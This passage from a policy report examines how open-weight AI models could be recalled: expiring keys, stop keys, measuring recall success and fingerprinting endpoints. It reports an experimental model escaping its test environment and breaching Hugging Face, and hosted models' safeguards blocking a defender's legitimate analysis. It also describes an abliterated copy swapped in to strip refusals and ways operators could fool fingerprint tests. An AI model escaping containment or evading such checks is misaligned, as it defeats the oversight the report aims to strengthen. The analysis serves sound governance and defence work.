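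Software mistakes can also defeat the hardware protection. Miller found that the Phala server involved in November's data leak was running in a developer mode that bypasses the protection. A key server would have to recognise that mode and refuse it. At NEAR AI, another provider, the weak point was SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. It lets an administrator update a model's weights remotely, as a rollback would require, but this function can also run incoming data as code. The function is supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw to reach one of SGLang's administrative functions and ran malicious code inside the protected machine.

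Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the rest of the attack. Apart from one audit in 2025, Miller knows of no professional review of the software these providers use. A network that adds a remote control for recalls also gives attackers something new to take over.

### Permissions that expire

A recall that takes effect only when a node restarts could take months. A developer can shorten this delay by issuing keys that expire. When a key expires, the protected software erases the weights from memory unless it has received a renewal. If keys last 24 hours and nodes renew at evenly spread times, half the nodes stop within 12 hours of a recall and the rest within 24. The OML format goes furthest, requiring a new permission for every request.

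Keys that expire sooner make a recall faster but the service more fragile. A day-long key server outage would stop the whole network if keys lasted 24 hours, and an ordinary internet fault could stop it if they lasted five minutes. The software also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't turn back to keep an old key valid.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed expiring permissions for the hardware itself. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that his "soft pause" could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Under one version of the plan, large AI machines would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could shut down only one owner's machines. The pause is meant for a global emergency and would be a poor way to withdraw one defective model,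 because it would stop all the others too.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also keep a model recallable for longer by first serving it from its own machines, perhaps to a small group of testers and then to the public, and publishing the weights only if no serious problems turn up. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four increasingly large versions over nine months and looked for misuse before releasing the next. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can stop the service, replace the model and delete every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all the copies once the weights are public.

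The case for waiting is that users find many problems quickly. OpenAI knew within two days that its GPT-4o update flattered people, and Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days. Even a month of hosted access would have exposed both problems.

Testing a model through hosted access shows less reliably what people will do once they have the weights. They can remove the safeguards or train the model for a harmful purpose, so the developer has to test these changes itself. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. Testers also have to use the model without receiving the weights, which could leak. Meta gave researchers the LLaMA weights, and they leaked within a week.

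Developers could add another stage in which a permissionless network serves an encrypted version with expiring keys. Independent operators would gain experience and income from the model, and the developer could still withdraw it if the hardware's protections weren't broken. The main drawback would be the delay, since a developer that waited months might lose users to a rival that didn't.

The table compares the designs by what a recall could achieve with each.

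| Design | What has to be trusted | Slowdown | What a recall could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unextractable model | Most participants | About 3% in simulation | All three aims, if the network agrees |
| OML with full encryption | The key's owner | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Service stop everywhere; remaining copies are useless |
| OML 1.0 | Hosts' fear of losing a deposit | Almost none | Penalties for hosts that are caught |
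| Protected hardware with expiring keys | Chip maker, approved software, key server | Under 7% for most requests | Service stop and replacement; remaining copies stay encrypted |
| Staged release | The developer | None | All three aims before publication, very little afterwards |

### Who would hold the stop key

Someone has to decide when to refuse a permission or stop a network. The developer is the obvious choice because it knows the model best and can act within minutes. But it may be reluctant to admit a defect. It could also go bankrupt, or receive an order from its government as Anthropic did in June. If the only key server shut down with the company, every user would lose the model for a reason unrelated to safety.

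Several organisations could share the power instead. If a renewal needs signatures from k of n organisations, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the model by refusing to sign. Under Buterin's plan, which requires all three signatures, any one body could stop the model. If five of nine had to sign, stopping it would take five refusals. Requiring fewer refusals makes a recall easier, but also makes it easier for a government or a criminal to force an unjustified shutdown.

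Cheng suggests having a program on a blockchain grant permissions, so that everyone can see the rules and the owner can't refuse people arbitrarily. This could work for a rule such as "anyone who pays may use the model". But a program can't determine on its own whether a model helps people build weapons, so a person or institution would still have to supply that judgment.

Unextractable models have no stop key unless the designers add one. In an earlier essay, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, Long (2024) explains that users would need to buy single-use credentials for inference from the people who helped train the model. One trainer could refuse to sell, but that would remove only that trainer's share of the supply. Long intends this because he wants no group to have total control. He compares losing access to advanced AI with living in a world where someone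 could arbitrarily cut people off from the internet.

In their later paper, Long and colleagues acknowledge that the design could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis", since outsiders could not disable or inspect the weights. As a remedy, they propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use.

If those participants voted to stop the model, they would probably stop it more completely than a vote on Gonka would, because the losing side on Gonka can download the weights and start again. Here the losers would have only fragments, unless those who refused to leave held every part between them. If the vote failed, the authority would have no developer or key server to turn to and would again have to pursue operators one by one. Long goes further in his paper on the no-off problem, writing that if a network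 could check its participants' work almost perfectly and with little overhead, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left.

The main objection to a stop key is that it defeats the purpose of a permissionless network. People choose these networks so that no company or government can take a model away from them, and a key that can stop a model in an emergency can also be used to censor it. The OML proposal by Cheng and colleagues has the same conflict, because it promises users models that are "immutable artifacts independent of their creators" but requires the owner's permission for every request.

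The objection is strong against a key held by one company or state, but weaker against stop keys in general. A network is permissionless if anyone can join it, even if somebody else decides which models it runs, as already happens on Chutes. Developers may also want such a key for commercial reasons. Long thinks companies will stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A system that can refuse people who haven't paid can also refuse everyone after a recall.

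Operators who don't want a stop key can avoid it for as long as other developers publish weights without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A stop key on a leading model would therefore control access to its most advanced abilities for some months, until an open model without a key caught up.

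## Checking what a recall achieved and dealing with the copies that remain

Unless a developer has built in a stop key, some copies of a model will probably survive any recall. Whoever ordered the recall then needs to know how much people can still use the model and what to do about the copies nobody could reach.

### Measuring the three aims

A service stop is the easiest aim to measure, because anyone can send requests to a public endpoint. An investigator can send a test request to every endpoint that advertises the model and count the replies. But one busy endpoint may handle more requests than fifty little-used ones, so counting tokens is better. Residual service is the model's daily token output as a share of its daily output before the recall. OpenRouter's figures would show only part of this, since they leave out direct requests and private use.

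Copy removal is much harder to measure. An investigator can count uploads on hubs and seeds in torrents, but not files on private disks, and there is no reliable count of the copies that existed before the recall. Download counts don't provide one, because a company's servers may download the same model thousands of times, and someone who downloads it once may pass it on to many others.

Two independent searches can give a rough total for public copies. Suppose one search finds 60 copies and another finds 50, and 30 copies appear on both lists. The second search found half of the copies that the first had found. If it also found half of all the others, the total is about 100:

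60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two searches, and the same method can estimate how many copies of a model exist. The estimate is too low if some copies are hidden from both searches, as renamed or encrypted files might be.

The measure of replacement is the share of the old model's traffic that has moved to the corrected version. Users who switch to another developer's model count towards a service stop but not towards replacement. Investigators should repeat all these measurements, because a torrent that has lost every seed can become available again two days later.

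### What product recalls achieve

Vehicle recalls are a useful yardstick because American carmakers have to report their results, for eight quarters and then once a year for three more years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calculates the completion rate as:

vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a completion rate of 61%, as of the fifth quarter of each recall, for recalls by the major makers of cars and other light vehicles between 2010 and 2022. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), which also covers heavy vehicles and school buses, gives an average of 73.4% for recalls begun in 2024.

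Product recalls work best when the maker can find the owner and has a repair ready. When owners hear within 60 days that a repair is available, about 80% of vehicles are repaired. When the repair takes more than a year to become available, only about half are. States register vehicles, which helps makers find the owners. For tyres, child seats and other equipment, average completion rates for 2024 recalls ranged from 12% to 57%, and NHTSA mainly blames the difficulty of tracing owners. People who download a model are usually even harder to trace.

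Recall figures for consumer goods depend on whether they include unsold stock. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives a correction rate of 65% across 865 cases that the agency closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. That rate includes products still with manufacturers and shops. Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) gives a separate figure for products in consumers' hands. For children's products recalled in 2022, companies dealt on average with 46% of all units but only 22% of those that consumers already had. Similarly, a developer that deletes its own upload has dealt only with the equivalent of unsold stock, and the copies on other people's disks are harder to remove.

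All these numbers come from the companies themselves. NHTSA can't verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired. Kids In Danger, a campaign group, asked for reports on 96 recalls and got usable data for 34. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its report *Consumer Product Safety Commission* that only 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of their required monthly reports. Reports from node operators would be even weaker evidence, because a mechanic can inspect a repaired car but an operator can't prove that no copy of a deleted model remains.

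Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7, a phone with a dangerous battery, did far better. After owners had exchanged nearly 85% of the recalled phones through its US programme, Samsung announced an update that limited charging to 60% and showed a reminder every time the owner charged the phone or turned on the screen. By December 2016 the US figure was 93%, and Fortune (2016) reported that another update would stop the remaining phones from charging at all. Verizon, the largest American carrier, initially refused to send that update because some customers might have no other phone, but it agreed in January. Samsung's *Our safety promise* puts the worldwide return rate at more than 96% of 3 million phones by 23 January 2017, which leaves fewer than 120,000 unreturned.

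It is unclear how much the updates contributed, since Samsung was also offering refunds and airlines had banned the phone. But the updates let Samsung act on phones whose owners had ignored every notice, whereas nobody can send an update to model weights stored on a stranger's disk.

### An illustrative recall

Suppose gateways carrying 90% of a model's traffic drop the model, which leaves the number of copies unchanged, and a fifth of that traffic moves to other providers. Those providers keep their original 10% and gain another 18%, so 28% of the original traffic is still served.

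More generally, if gateways with a share g of the traffic drop the model and a fraction m of that traffic moves to other providers, residual service is:

(1 − g) + g × m

If persuading the last few gateways raises g from 90% to 99%, residual service falls only to about 21%, because a fifth of the displaced traffic still finds another provider. Halving m to 10% while g stays at 90% lowers it to 19%. Once the large gateways have acted, offering users a replacement they like may therefore reduce residual service more than pursuing the small gateways.

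The remaining providers would have to handle 2.8 times their previous traffic, which they might not manage while chips are scarce. If they couldn't, residual service would start below 28% and rise as they added hardware.

Stopping 72% of the service is about as good as a typical vehicle recall, but it is less permanent than repairing a car because any provider with a copy of the weights can start serving the model again. The total also doesn't show which users stopped using the model. If 1% of the original traffic came from people misusing the model, and all of them found another provider, misuse would not have fallen, and its share of the remaining traffic would have risen to 3.6%.

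### Telling which model an endpoint runs

An operator can keep serving a recalled model under another name, so investigators need a way to identify it. A matching file hash is conclusive, but someone who can only send requests to an endpoint can't compute one. They have to rely on the operator or, as on Chutes, on a validator with access to the node. A mismatch proves little, because compressing or fine-tuning the model changes its hash.

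Statistical tests need only answers from the endpoint. Researchers have mostly developed them for customers who pay for one model and suspect they are getting a cheaper one. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the answers plausibly come from the same source. An endpoint may also swap models for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method that estimates this share and tries to identify the substitute, as a recall requires. The tests cover models from five families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

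Different tests identify models by different features of their output. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, and evaluates the method on 16 commercial endpoints. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks a model to generate something at random, because each model has its own biases when doing so. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model a task and a set of tools and records which tool it picks. This method detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tested. *AgentProv* argues that ordinary text is becoming a less reliable fingerprint for models that work as agents.

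False alarms are a serious problem for a recall. An honest provider's answers may differ from the auditor's because it compresses the weights or uses different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats a test as valid only if it wrongly flags each honest endpoint at most 10% of the time. Suppose an authority applied a test that just met this standard to 1,000 endpoints, 20 of which ran the recalled model. Even if the test caught all 20, it could also flag 98 of the 980 honest ones, so only about one in six flagged endpoints would be running the recalled model. Repeating the test might not help, because the settings that caused a false alarm would still be in place.

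A determined operator could also cheat on a fingerprint test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass one. An operator who recognised the test prompts could also forward them to an approved model and use the recalled one for all other requests.

A network whose nodes cooperate can check more thoroughly by having some nodes repeat the work of others. In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the checker already has the finished answer, so it can run the whole text through the model in a single pass instead of generating it one token at a time, as the original node had to. The checker then compares the model's internal values with those from the original node, allowing for small differences between graphics cards.

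*VeriLLM* puts the compute needed for checking at about 1% of that needed for inference. In its formula, this percentage rises with the prompt's share of the text. It is 1% for a 10-token prompt with a 990-token answer, but 50% for a prompt and answer of equal length. The method also assumes that most checkers across the network are honest, so it could help a network enforce a recall only if its members support it.

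Hardware certificates depend less on the operator's honesty. If a protected processor's signed report covers the hash of the weights, a customer can confirm which model is running, as long as nobody has bypassed the hardware's protections. An operator hiding a recalled model would not offer a certificate, so certificates help most on networks that reject any node without one.

Developers could make identification easier by building a watermark into a model before release. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of open technical problems, describe two kinds of watermark. The software adds one kind while the model writes, and a user can switch it off. The other kind is in the weights themselves, but even this can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting less important weights). They also checked the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded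 language-model families released in 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing copies, although some developers may use one without reporting it.

According to the survey, comparing two sets of weights directly is more promising, since testing whether one model descends from another takes little computing power. Mapping every relationship on a hub is impractical with current methods, but a recall only requires comparing each upload with one known model. Existing methods still perform poorly on merged and distilled models, and they require access to the weights, which a private endpoint doesn't provide.

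### The swap at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and serves open-weight models. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the model behind one of the company's endpoints with a publicly available abliterated copy. The copy answered customers' requests for about 53 hours.

Prime Intellect later tested the intruder's version. The model scored the same as before on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to help customers. But it had almost stopped refusing harmful requests.

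| Test of harmful requests | Prompts | Refused by the original | Refused by the swapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A check on capability alone would therefore have missed the swap. A fingerprint test that uses only harmless prompts might have missed it too, since abliteration is meant to leave a model's other behaviour alone. A test of refusals, the behaviour that changed, would have caught it with very few requests. Suppose an auditor sends five prompts like those in JailbreakBench and raises the alarm if the model refuses fewer than three. If the original refuses 98% of the time and the copy 1%, the auditor would wrongly flag the original about once in 13,000 tests and miss the copy about once in 100,000. After a recall, investigators should likewise test for the defect that prompted it.

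The repair was fairly simple because Prime Intellect alone controlled the endpoint. It could restore the right file without anyone's permission, and it knew which customers to contact. It advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from that period. On a permissionless network, the person who swapped the model might be the node's own operator, who wouldn't want to change it back. The abliterated weights were already public before the intruder used them, and repairing one endpoint didn't remove the other copies.

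### Reducing the harm from surviving copies

Responders can still warn people, strengthen whatever the model might attack, offer a better alternative and watch for misuse. A useful warning would list the hashes and names of known copies, describe the defect and include a short test for it, so that people with a compressed or renamed version could check it themselves. Hubs could send the warning to users who had to log in to download the model, and networks could send it to their nodes. If the model gives bad medical advice, most people who receive the warning will want to stop using it. If the model is unusually good at hacking, publicity may attract people who want to misuse it, as news of the kino.to raid seems to have drawn visitors to pirate sites, so it may be wiser to warn likely targets privately first.

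Fixing the weaknesses that a model exploits protects against every copy at once, including those nobody knows about. Hugging Face did this after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that used two flaws to run code on the company's machines. Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The same attack would now fail whichever model carried it out. But a capable model may find new flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but that blocks only one route to a biological weapon.

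A better replacement from any developer would draw users away from the old model. Making the replacement safe is harder if its weights are also public. Casper and colleagues report that when outside testers retrain models to remove their safeguards, even the best defences fail after a few hundred training steps. An attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

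Protection seems to last longer when the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, particularly if they remove a whole technical field. Even then, a model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. A corrected version can therefore fix an accidental defect for everyone who adopts it, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse.

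The survey describes monitoring as essential but underdeveloped. Nobody can monitor all uses of an open-weight model from one place, the way a company can monitor its own service. The survey calls for tools that can test thousands of models efficiently. Investigators could already use such tools on public uploads and endpoints, but they might discover private use only through the harm it caused.

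Even then, the victim may not be able to tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the July attack but didn't know which model had carried it out. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had come from an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. Someone investigating misuse of a recalled model might have equally good logs but no developer willing to come forward.

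### What a recall could cost defenders

The July attack also shows why defenders may want a model that nobody can take away from them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's log with leading models hosted by other companies. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials the attacker had collected never left Hugging Face's systems.

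Fortune (2026) reports that this choice of model attracted more attention than the attack. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model before an incident, and to make sure it is one they can run themselves. Few could do so on short notice, since GLM-5.2 takes more than 370 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

If a government had recalled GLM-5.2 in June for its hacking ability, Hugging Face might have had to give up the tool it needed in July. The recall would not have prevented the attack, which came from an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. This case is a strong argument against recalling models merely because they can help with hacking, since defenders use the same skill, but a weaker one against recalling a particular model when others of similar ability remain available. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument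 against safety measures on hosted models".

Companies that host models could also make defenders less dependent on open weights. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes that a security team send the host proof of its identity, its purpose and the source of its logs, so that the host can relax its safeguards for that job. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for this kind of exchange, so it has an interest in the idea. If it worked, a recall would harm defenders less, but they would still have to trust the host with sensitive logs and depend on it to approve their request in time.

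A recall order could instead let vetted security teams keep their copies. They would need approval before an attack, because a team responding to one can't wait weeks for a licence. Approving more teams would make the exemption more useful, but it would also raise the chance that one of them leaks the weights.
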